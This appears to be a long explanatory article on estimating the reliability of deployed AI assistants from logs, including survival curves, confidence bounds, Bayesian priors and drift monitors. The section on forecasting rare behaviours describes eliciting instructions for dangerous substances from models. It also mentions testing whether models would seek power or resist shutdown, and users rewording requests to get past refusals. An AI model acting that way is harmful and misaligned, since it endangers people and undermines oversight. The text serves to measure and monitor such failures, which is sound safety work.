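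The shop has a similar problem when a safeguard blocks a refund. The log records the attempt, but not whether the assistant would have corrected itself or a member of staff would have caught the error. The shop's definition of failure sometimes determines how to count the run. If its requirements forbid the attempt itself, the run counts as a failure. If they forbid only an incorrect payment, the safeguard prevented a failure, and the failure rate describes the assistant together with its safeguard, so it would not apply if the shop removed the safeguard.

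### Competing events and repeated failures

A competing event makes the failure of interest impossible, as when an operator stops a job for good. The analyst can then ask how quickly jobs fail while they are running or what share of all jobs end in failure, and the two answers can be very different.

For the second question, the usual method is the Aalen–Johansen estimator. At each failure time, it multiplies the share of jobs that have neither failed nor stopped by the fraction of them that fail at that moment, and adds up the results. For the six jobs this gives

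(1 × 1/6) + (4/6 × 1/4) + (2/6 × 1/2) = 1/2.

Half of the jobs fail within 50 hours. Subtracting the Kaplan–Meier estimate from 1 gives 69%, which estimates the share that would fail in that time if nobody stopped any jobs. This estimate assumes that the stops were unrelated to the risk of failure. The 50% figure needs no assumption about what the stopped jobs would have done, but it depends on how often operators stop jobs. If an operator stopped every job after five hours, the figure would fall to zero even though the agent was no more reliable.

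Analysts must make the same choice when they fit regression models. To study what makes jobs fail while they run, the analyst censors each job at the competing event. A Fine–Gray model, which concerns the share of jobs that eventually fail, keeps those jobs in the calculation even though they can no longer fail. Gurov intended to censor lines of code when someone rewrote them, but mistakenly kept them in the analysis as if they could still be deleted, for 1,081 days on average. Because long lines are rewritten more often, length seemed to protect lines from deletion more strongly as they aged. After the correction, the effect faded with age instead. The software gave no warning, and Gurov found the error by comparing the database query with the definition in the paper.

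A survival curve covers only the first failure of each job, so repeated failures need another method. Pan and colleagues recommend modelling the running total of failures, N(t), and comparing it before and after a repair. To estimate the average total, the analyst divides the number of failures at each moment by the number of jobs under observation at that moment, then adds the results. Suppose the shop restarts the job that failed at 10 hours, and it fails again at 25. Six jobs were under observation at the first failure and five at the second, so the average by 25 hours is 1/6 + 1/5, or about 0.37 failures per job.

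Treating each restart as a new job is reasonable only if the restart returns the agent to its original state. An agent that keeps its memory may keep a false note that caused the first failure.

### Survival studies of AI agents

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, estimated survival curves from 84,540 runs with eight AI models. The runs came from a controlled experiment, not a service log. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow and end the run, or wait for two at the end. Taking one early counted as a failure, and 14,025 runs failed. Runs that reached step 20 without failing were right-censored.

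Some models had a low, nearly flat hazard, some failed mostly at the start, and others had a hazard that peaked once early and again late. At any given step, the odds of failure were 8.65 times as high for agents told to play a child as for those told to play an adult. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that the task does not represent real deployment. Its censoring is also unusually simple because every unfinished run stops at the same step, whereas users and operators can stop a real job at any time and for any reason.

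A limited search of research papers found no survival analysis of failures in an AI service's own log. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) proposes using the method for deployed agents but labels its survival curves a hypothesis. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) applies the method to a live social network of AI agents, but the event it studies is a reply to a comment rather than a failure.

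The closest work on real records is *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), which tracked 648,959 lines of code that humans and AI agents wrote for public software projects. It followed each line until someone changed it or until December 31, 2025. A change is not necessarily a failure, since developers also edit sound code to add features. The hazard of a change was 17% lower for agent code than for human code when each batch of merged code had equal weight. The difference was not significant when each line had equal weight, because a few huge batches then dominated the result.

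Why code was changed is better evidence of its reliability than whether it was changed. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) treated different reasons for changes as competing events in 182 projects. Agent and human code changed at similar overall rates, but agent code had a 46% higher rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a follow-up to their first study, Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data and found that the result for corrective changes varied with the classifier used to assign the reasons.

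The follow-up also shows how much clustering matters in survival analysis, since one edit can change hundreds of lines in a project at once. Rahman and colleagues ran 22 analyses comparing code by Devin, an autonomous programming agent, with human code across projects. Devin's code appeared to be changed sooner in 15 of them when lines were treated as independent, but in only three when the analyses allowed for links between lines in the same project. That was no more than they got after shuffling the labels at random.

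## What a record with no serious failures shows

Nobody found a disclosure of another customer's data in the shop's 200,000 conversations, so the observed rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. An assistant that disclosed data once in every 200,000 conversations on average would still have a 37% chance of producing a log with no disclosures. The shop needs to know how high the true rate could be before such a log would be surprising.

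### The rule of three

If every conversation has the same probability p of a disclosure, and one disclosure doesn't make another more likely, the probability of n conversations without any is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

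p ≈ 3 / n.

By the rule of three, the bound on the disclosure rate for 200,000 conversations is about 1 in 67,000. The assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day, or 730,000 a year, so a rate at the bound would mean about 11 disclosures a year.

The bound depends on which conversations count and on how well the checker detects disclosures. The shop replaced its model after day 60, and it may have no good reason to count the old version's conversations as evidence about the new one. If the checker catches only half of all disclosures, they appear in the log at a rate of p/2, so the rule of three limits p/2 and the bound on p doubles.

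| Conversations that count | Share of disclosures the checker catches | 95% upper bound | Disclosures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200,000 | All | 1 in 67,000 | 11 |
| All 200,000 | Half | 1 in 33,000 | 22 |
| New version's 80,000 | All | 1 in 27,000 | 27 |
| New version's 80,000 | Half | 1 in 13,000 | 55 |

The shop can't use this log to measure how many disclosures its checker misses, because the log contains no known disclosures. The 80% sensitivity assumed earlier was for failures in general. The shop could insert invented disclosures into copies of real transcripts and count how many the checker flags. If it flags 10 out of 20, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. At 27%, the bound for the whole log would be about 1 in 18,000.

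Only conversations in which a disclosure was possible count toward the exposure. If the assistant opens customer accounts only when someone asks for a refund, the log holds 10,000 relevant conversations, and the upper bound on the disclosure rate is about 1 in 3,300 refund conversations. That bound still allows 11 disclosures a year while refunds make up 5% of all conversations, but 22 if their share doubles.

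### The chance of another clean run

An assessor needs a prior to state the probability that the true failure rate lies below some value, because a confidence bound does not give that probability. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean conversations, the probability density of p is proportional to (1 − p)^n. With this prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of being below about 3/n, which is practically the same as the confidence bound.

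The same prior also gives the probability that the next m conversations will be clean. Averaging (1 − p)^m over the updated probabilities gives

[1 / (n + m + 1)] ÷ [1 / (n + 1)] = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

If m equals n, the result is about one half, however long the clean run has been. The shop's assistant has a 50% chance of handling another 200,000 conversations without a disclosure, and a 22% chance of handling the 730,000 it receives in a year without one.

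*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the equivalent result for software that runs continuously. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of lasting another t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that the prior behind this result is unrealistic. For the shop, a uniform prior implies a 50% chance that the assistant discloses data in more than half of its conversations, which nobody who had tried the assistant would accept. The result still shows how little a clean record can establish without other evidence.

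### Why observation alone cannot show extreme reliability

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about systems with far stricter reliability targets than a shop's. Civil airliners were commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But with no prior evidence, an assessor would need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years of operation, to conclude that the system had an even chance of running another billion hours without failure.

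Prior evidence can replace observation only if it already nearly justifies the conclusion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants to conclude that a program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. The assessor must already put the chance at 45.8% before the test, so a test without failures adds only about four percentage points.

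Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence that a system meets a strict reliability target. A good development method could provide some, but most methods have short records. If ten earlier products of a method all met their targets, and the assessor had no other information about the method, the probability that the next product will meet its target is (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 92%. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and the real surroundings may differ. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence supports somewhat stronger claims, but not strong enough for the strictest targets.

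Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by calculating how long testing would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

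Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't shorten it enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a reliability growth model to a program whose failure rate had fallen as programmers removed six bugs. According to the model, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target only after they had removed 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second, don't qualify.

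In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that the lowest failure probability anyone can credibly claim depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect. They reject the fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, that readers sometimes inferred from the 1993 papers, and faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests feasible. But as tests grow longer, doubts about whether the checker would recognise a failure start to matter more than the number of demands. If a chatbot answers a billion requests with no recorded serious failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a billion on the probability of such a failure, but only if the checker would have recognised one and the system stayed the same throughout.

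### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a demand, the rule of three gives the distance that cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher:

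n = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. When RAND's "Driving to Safety" came out in 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

Even that distance would show only that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers. Measuring their death rate would take far longer, because enough deaths would have to occur. An interval of 20% either side of the estimate needs about 96 deaths, since 1.96/√96 is 0.2, and at the human rate 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. The fleet of 100 cars would take 400 years to drive that distance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, a contributor objects that the fleet could be larger. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year,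 they would cover the distance in 14 years. A larger fleet does make the measurement more feasible, but those 100,000 cars would already be on public roads, and the evidence would arrive only after the deaths had occurred.

The calculation also assumes that the cars and roads stay the same throughout, and it leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it is driven.

### Adding what engineers already know

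Suppose a small conventional program sits between the shop's assistant and the customer database and releases only the records of the customer who has logged in. After reviewing and testing this program, the shop's engineers are 80% confident that the disclosure rate is at most 1 in a million. They want to claim that it is at most 1 in 100,000.

The engineers can defend only the 80%, not a full prior, so they use conservative Bayesian inference. For the shop, it works as follows:

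1. The engineers state what they can defend. There is an 80% probability that the rate is at most 1 in a million, and a 20% probability that it is somewhere above that.
2. They find the least favourable prior that fits this statement. It puts the whole 80% at exactly 1 in a million, because a lower rate would make the clean log easier to explain and so strengthen the claim. It puts the 20% just above 1 in 100,000, where the claim is false but a clean log is still as likely as it can be.
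3. They calculate the probability of 200,000 clean conversations at each rate, which is 0.819 at 1 in a million and 0.135 at 1 in 100,000.
4. They apply Bayes' theorem to get the probability that the claim is true:

(0.8 × 0.819) / (0.8 × 0.819 + 0.2 × 0.135) ≈ 0.96.

Any other prior that fits the engineers' statement would give at least 96%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that a prior concentrated on two points in this way is the least favourable for this kind of claim.

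The result depends heavily on how confident the engineers were at the start.

| Confidence before the log that the rate is at most 1 in a million | Confidence after the log that it is at most 1 in 100,000 | Rate they can claim with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 1 in 37,000 |
| 50% | 86% | 1 in 64,000 |
| 80% | 96% | 1 in 114,000 |

Strong prior evidence supports claiming a lower failure rate than the 1 in 67,000 given by the rule of three, while weak prior evidence supports only a higher one. A log with no serious failures, however long, could not support a claim below 1 in a million, because the engineers have stated no belief about rates below that.

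Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they reworked RAND's problem. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. Zhao and colleagues suggest that high initial confidence could come from a simple safety system, separate from the machine-learning software, that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

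When the record includes deaths, the conservative method loses its advantage and needs more miles than a uniform prior. In one comparison, the record includes 43 deaths and the goal is to show that the cars' death rate is 20% below the human rate. This takes 6.4 billion miles with a uniform prior and 79 billion with the conservative method, again starting from 90% confidence. Under the least favourable prior, a safe car would now be so safe that 43 deaths would be very unlikely, so the deaths are strong evidence that the car is not safe.

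### How a poor prior misleads

A prior chosen for mathematical convenience can contribute most of the conclusion without anyone noticing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, the assessor needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three broad ranges of failure rate, and assume the worst within each range. The requirement rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where they draw the boundaries. Most of the apparent evidence in the first calculation therefore came from the exact shape of the prior, which the assessor would have no reason to believe in.

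A cautious choice of prior can also lead to overconfidence, because, as Zhao and colleagues show, the least favourable prior for one question can be too favourable for another. Suppose the shop's engineers use the prior that maximises the expected number of disclosures to support their claim about 1 in 100,000. That prior puts their 20% doubt at a rate of about 1 in 156,000, where disclosures are fairly frequent but a clean log is still quite likely. Since that rate is below the limit they claim, the calculation would give 100% confidence instead of 96%.

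The conservative method doesn't test whether the starting belief is justified. If the engineers' review justified only 10% confidence in the database program but they entered 80%, they would report 96% when they should have reported 40%.

### When one failure makes another more likely

Every calculation so far treats the conversations as independent, but disclosures may occur in clusters. For example, a fault in the shop's temporary storage could show one customer's order to everyone who writes in until somebody restarts the server. The assistant could go for months without a disclosure and then make dozens in an afternoon.

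Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what such clustering does to a clean record. They use a model with two quantities: x, the overall probability of failure on a demand, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed immediately by another. The probability of n demands without a failure is

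(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n − 1).

If λ equals x, a failure doesn't change the risk on the next demand, and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ is larger, clean runs become more likely for the same overall failure rate. For small x, setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives a bound of roughly 3 / [n(1 − λ)]. With λ at 0.75, disclosures come in runs of four on average, and the shop's bound rises from 1 in 67,000 to about 1 in 17,000. At that rate, the shop could expect 44 disclosures a year in 11 separate incidents. The rule of three limits the number of incidents, and it limits the number of disclosures only if each incident involves just one.

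If λ equals 1, every demand has the same outcome as the first. The probability of a clean record is then 1 − x, however long the record is. A system with an overall failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests, and tests after the first would add no information.

Few assessors would believe in such an extreme case, but many could not rule it out. Salako and Zhao let the assessor assign it a small probability and then take the least favourable prior, as before. As clean demands accumulate, confidence in the system rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. It would keep rising towards certainty under the usual assumption of independence.

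The shop's figures show why. Suppose the engineers keep their 80% confidence in a rate of at most 1 in a million, but give a 5% probability to the possibility that failures are linked, and take this from the 20% they had put on a bad system. In the worst case the links are perfect and the disclosure rate is just above 1 in 100,000. After 200,000 clean conversations, their confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 is

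(0.8 × 0.819) / (0.8 × 0.819 + 0.15 × 0.135 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.90.

Confidence was 96% under the assumption that failures are independent. Without that assumption, it peaks at 91% after about 330,000 conversations and never reaches 95%. After 2 million conversations it falls to 68%, lower than before the log began. This is because even an assistant that discloses data once in a million conversations would probably have done so by then, whereas a system with perfectly linked failures would almost certainly still have a clean log.

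Confidence falls here only because λ can reach 1. If the engineers could show that λ is at most 0.75, long clean runs would be evidence against the bad system too, and confidence would eventually rise towards certainty. In practice, an unexpectedly long clean record is a reason to check whether the demands were too easy or the checker was missing failures. Salako and Zhao list both as possible explanations.

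*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), a follow-up paper, identifies an exception. If the system might have no faults, a clean record can't eventually undermine confidence in it, because a faultless system would always produce one. If the engineers were 80% confident that disclosures cannot happen, their confidence would rise and level off at 0.8 / 0.85, or about 94%. Such a belief may be defensible for a short database program but not for a language model. The paper also shows that a record with a few isolated failures can sometimes justify more confidence than a perfect one, because isolated failures are evidence that failures don't cluster.

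### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing went wrong. A language model can provide more information, because the same request can produce different responses on different runs. Two requests may both get a safe response the first time, even if one would get a harmful response once in a hundred attempts and the other once in a billion.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. They call the probability that a given request produces a particular unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method has four steps:

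1. Take a sample of requests from the same source as the requests the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each request's elicitation probability, either by running it many times or by reading from the model the probability it assigns to a specific harmful response.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities, convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
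4. Extend the line to a much smaller share, such as the top 1 in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line is an assumption, though extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives reasons to expect it for many kinds of data. Suppose, as an invented example, that in a sample of 1,000 requests the tenth-riskiest has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 10⁻⁴. Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, each further tenfold step reduces it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest of 100,000 requests should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, although the highest in the sample was 0.01%.

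Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

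Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact response or keyword, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same harmful answer. In a smaller test, the researchers ran each of 10,000 requests at least 100 times and searched the full responses for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, though a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do.

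The forecasts hold only if future requests come from the same source as the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their requests, for instance to get past a refusal. The largest deployments they simulated were at most 1,000 times the size of the sample. The forecasts also assume that the ten highest probabilities already show how the extreme cases behave, so a rare kind of request that is missing from the sample could make them wrong.

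After 1,000 responses with no serious failures, the rule of three puts a 95% upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on the average failure rate, which allows up to 300 failures in 100,000 requests. The bound doesn't show whether the real number is likely to be 300 or none. The extrapolation estimates that number, but it has no guaranteed error rate, and in the main test it was too low about a third of the time. The bound is too low at most 5% of the time if its assumptions hold, and it needs no assumption about how risk is distributed among requests.

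The shop's log doesn't contain elicitation probabilities, so the shop would have to estimate them by rerunning a sample of its conversations many times each. If it ran 1,000 conversations 500 times each and saw no disclosure, all the estimates would be zero, and there would be no line to fit. Those 500,000 runs also wouldn't justify a bound of 3 in 500,000 for new conversations, because they would cover requests from only 1,000 customers.

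## When the users, the requests or the system change

Every rate calculated from the shop's log describes 100 days in which 5% of conversations were about refunds, the refund policy stayed the same and engineers replaced the model once. After day 100, the mix of requests, the policy or the system could change, and each change affects the old rates differently.

| Change | Example in the shop | What the log shows without new labels | What requires new labels |
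|---|---|---|---|
| A new mix of familiar requests | Refunds rise from 5% to 30% of conversations | The new shares, once someone sorts requests by topic | Whether each type still fails as often as before |
| A new relation between a request and its correct answer | The shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 | Usually nothing | The failure rate under the new policy |
| A new system | Engineers replace the model, its prompt, a tool or a safeguard | The new version, if the log records it, and shifts in answer length or tool errors | Whether the new system fails more often |

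The policy change is the hardest to notice. A customer asks whether an item bought three weeks ago can be returned, and the assistant says yes, which was correct until the policy changed today. The transcript looks normal, and a checker that still uses the old policy will pass it. Pan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed. They want operators to document every change to a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow, and to retest whatever it affects. If an agent can modify itself, they treat each change it keeps as a new version.

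### Reweighting the old failure rates

If only the mix of conversations changes, the shop can calculate its new failure rate from the old log. Suppose that 155 of the 250 failures occurred in the 10,000 refund conversations and 95 in the 190,000 routine ones, a more uneven split than in the earlier examples. Refund conversations then fail 15.5 times per 1,000 and routine ones 0.5 times per 1,000.

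As before, the overall rate is the sum of each type's failure probability times its share. If the failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on stay the same while the shares change to v₁, v₂ and so on, the new rate is

p_new = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + …

In failures per 1,000 conversations, this gives

old mix: 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 15.5 = 1.25

new mix: 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 15.5 = 5.0.

The overall failure rate quadruples even though the model is the same. A change in the mix of conversations can also hide a decline in reliability. If refunds fell to 2% of conversations while both types began to fail 50% more often, the overall rate would drop slightly, to 1.2 per 1,000.

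The new estimate depends mainly on the 10,000 refund conversations. Chance variation in the two counts gives it a 95% interval of about 4.3 to 5.7 failures per 1,000, if failures are independent. Failure rates for rarer types of conversation are less certain. Suppose that 40 of the routine conversations were about gift cards and one of them failed. The estimated rate is 25 per 1,000, but one more failure would have doubled it, and the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 132. This uncertainty has little effect on the overall rate while gift cards make up 0.02% of conversations. If a promotion raises their share to 10%, they could add anything from 0.06 to 13 failures per 1,000 to the overall rate.

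If the log has no records of a type of conversation, there is no failure rate to reweight for that type. If 2% of new conversations concern a service the shop has just launched, they could add anywhere from 0 to 20 failures per 1,000 conversations, and nothing in the log can narrow that range.

Reweighting also assumes that conversations within each type stay equally difficult. A surge of refund requests after Christmas might include a higher proportion of disputed cases than the 10,000 in the log, and the estimate of 5 per 1,000 would then be too low. Checking a sample of new refund conversations would test this assumption.

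### Reliability under a stated profile

HIP-LLM (for "hierarchical imprecise probability"), a method developed by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, estimates a language model's reliability under whatever operational profile the assessor specifies. It groups types of task into domains, such as coding and reasoning. It treats domains as independent but assumes that task types within a domain have related success rates, so evidence about one type informs the estimates for the others in that domain.

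Suppose the average success rate in a domain is μ, and a type has C successes in N tasks. The estimated success rate for that type is

(C + μν) / (N + ν),

where ν expresses how similar the types are. The effect is the same as adding ν imaginary tasks with the domain's average success rate. If the shop's average is 99.5% and ν is 200, the estimated failure rate for gift cards falls from 25 to 8.3 per 1,000. The refund estimate barely moves, from 15.5 to 15.3, because it rests on 10,000 conversations. This makes rare types more stable, but it misleads if gift-card conversations are unlike the others.

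Assessors rarely know μ or ν, so HIP-LLM accepts ranges of prior beliefs about them and reports the highest and lowest results. In a simplified version for the shop, varying ν from 50 to 500 gives a gift-card failure rate between 6.5 and 13.9 per 1,000. HIP-LLM then weights the types by their shares, combines the domains in the same way, and calculates the probability of completing a chosen number of future tasks without failure.

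Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no records of real use, so they tested HIP-LLM on four benchmarks, two of programming tasks and two of reading questions. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5. They used the sizes of the benchmarks as a stand-in for an operational profile, which gave coding a 14.9% share and reasoning 85.1%.

The mix of reading questions affected GPT-4o's accuracy far more than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The questions come from RACE-H, a set of high-school comprehension questions, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The figures below are weighted averages of the published accuracies.

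| Model | 10% RACE-H, 90% BoolQ | 90% RACE-H, 10% BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 85% |

The overall ranking of the models is less trustworthy. The paper ranks GPT-4o a close second to Sonnet 4.5, but applying the paper's weights to its reported accuracies gives GPT-4o 68%, the lowest score, and the other three models 80% or 81%.

Tests on simulated data with a known success rate of 58.6% also gave mixed results. With 1,900 tasks, using the true profile instead of the benchmark sizes reduced HIP-LLM's error from 1.1–1.5 percentage points to 0.4–1.2. With 19,000 tasks, the true profile seemed to increase the error from almost nothing to about 0.7 points. But those figures probably contain a mistake, because the medians reported for that case are below the 90% range reported with them, which is impossible. The experiments show how to include a profile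 in the calculation, but not how well the method would predict failures in a real service.

### Detecting a change in a running log

Reweighting helps only after someone has noticed a change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as detecting when a stream of results begins to behave differently. A monitor should detect real changes quickly and raise few false alarms, but improving one usually worsens the other.

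A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses that would look unremarkable on any single day. If xₜ is the number of failures on day t, the chart's value is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k),

and it raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen threshold. The shop expects 2.5 failures a day and wants to know if the rate doubles to 5. A suitable k is 3.6, the count that would be equally likely at either rate. On normal days the sum tends to fall back to zero, and after a doubling it grows by about 1.4 a day. With a threshold of 7, the shop would typically wait about five days for an alarm. False alarms would be at least 125 days apart on average, if failures are independent.

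Repeating an ordinary significance test every day makes false alarms likely. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, so 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated a standard test after every observation in simulated streams of scores from an AI checker. When nothing had changed, the test raised an alarm in 75% of streams on one data set and 67% on another.

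Sequential tests allow continuous checking. The shop can start with an evidence value of 1 and multiply it each day by how much likelier that day's count is at 5 failures a day than at 2.5. Under the Poisson model, the multiplier is

2^xₜ × e^(−2.5).

If the rate is still 2.5, the multiplier averages 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the shop looks. This follows from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If the chance were higher, stopping at 20 would give an average above 1.

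In this invented example, the failure rate doubles after day 4.

| Day | Failures | Cumulative sum | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 6 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 5 | 3.8 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 7 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| 9 | 6 | 10.0 | 46.5 |

The cumulative sum passes 7 on day 7, and the evidence passes 20 on day 9. The evidence takes longer because it fell during the four normal days. After 100 normal days, it would need about 80 days to recover, so practical versions of the method restart it at intervals. With restarts, they limit how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of ever having one.

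Both methods can still fail if their assumptions are wrong. A single outage that caused 30 failures would set off both of the shop's alarms, even if the assistant worked normally the next day. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that sequential detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs on real forecast data that violated their assumptions. The automatic response to the alarms caused the harm, so the paper recommends testing a detector on data known to be normal and evaluating the response separately. The shop might, for example, read a sample of conversations before withdrawing a model.

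### Locating the change

An alarm may mean that the checker has changed. If the shop uses a language model to label failures, an update to that model could raise the number of flags even if the assistant stays the same. Li addresses this with a fixed set of examples that people have already labelled. The current checker scores one of them after every five new items. Because the examples never change, a shift in their scores must come from the checker.

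With 200 such examples, Li's method detected a switch to a different checking model in 60 of 60 runs on one data set and 50 of 60 on the other. It never attributed the change to the monitored system. Giving the checker a stricter prompt was a harder test, because the lower scores looked like a decline in the system. The method still identified the checker as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first data set and in all 120 on the second. But the system had also become worse in half of those runs, and the method does not report both changes at once. With only 50 examples, scored once every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed a simulated change in the checker to the system in 48 of 60 runs.

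Overall averages can hide a change that affects only some conversations. In Li's simulations, a monitor that combined all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one of them, whereas separate monitors could. The shop should therefore chart refund conversations separately, with a higher threshold for each chart to keep the total number of false alarms down.

Some monitors are designed to ignore changes in how often an outcome occurs overall. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes one for models that predict loan defaults. Each month, the monitor takes the number of defaults as given and tests whether risk scores still have the expected relation to who defaults. A recession that multiplied every borrower's odds of default by the same factor would not set it off, but a change in that relation could. The monitor requires fresh labels showing who defaulted.

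### Whether to keep the old records

After a change, an analyst can pool the old and new records as if nothing had happened, or discard the old ones. Discarding them can make the assessment more lenient. Salako and Muhammad cite 1997 work by Littlewood and Wright on software that fails during a test and is then repaired. In that case, it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes, and assume the repair made no difference, than to restart the count.

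Suppose engineers must show with 95% confidence that a program fails at most once in 10,000 demands, which takes 30,000 demands without a failure. The program fails on demand 1,000, and they repair it. If they restart the count, they need another 30,000 demands without a failure. Counting the earlier failure instead raises the required total to about 47,400 demands, so about 46,400 remain. In this simple calculation, keeping the record requires fewer further demands than restarting if the failure comes late. After a failure on demand 25,000, for example, about 22,400 would remain.

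Assessors can also make partial use of the old record, instead of pooling it with the new one or discarding it. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed this approach in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to apply it to a driverless car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer.

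The assessor's main belief is that the probability of failure per driving scenario is no higher in summer than in winter. The assessor is 90% confident of this, partly because adverse scenarios fall from 14% of the total in winter to 9% in summer. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000. The assessor wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 1,000 in summer.

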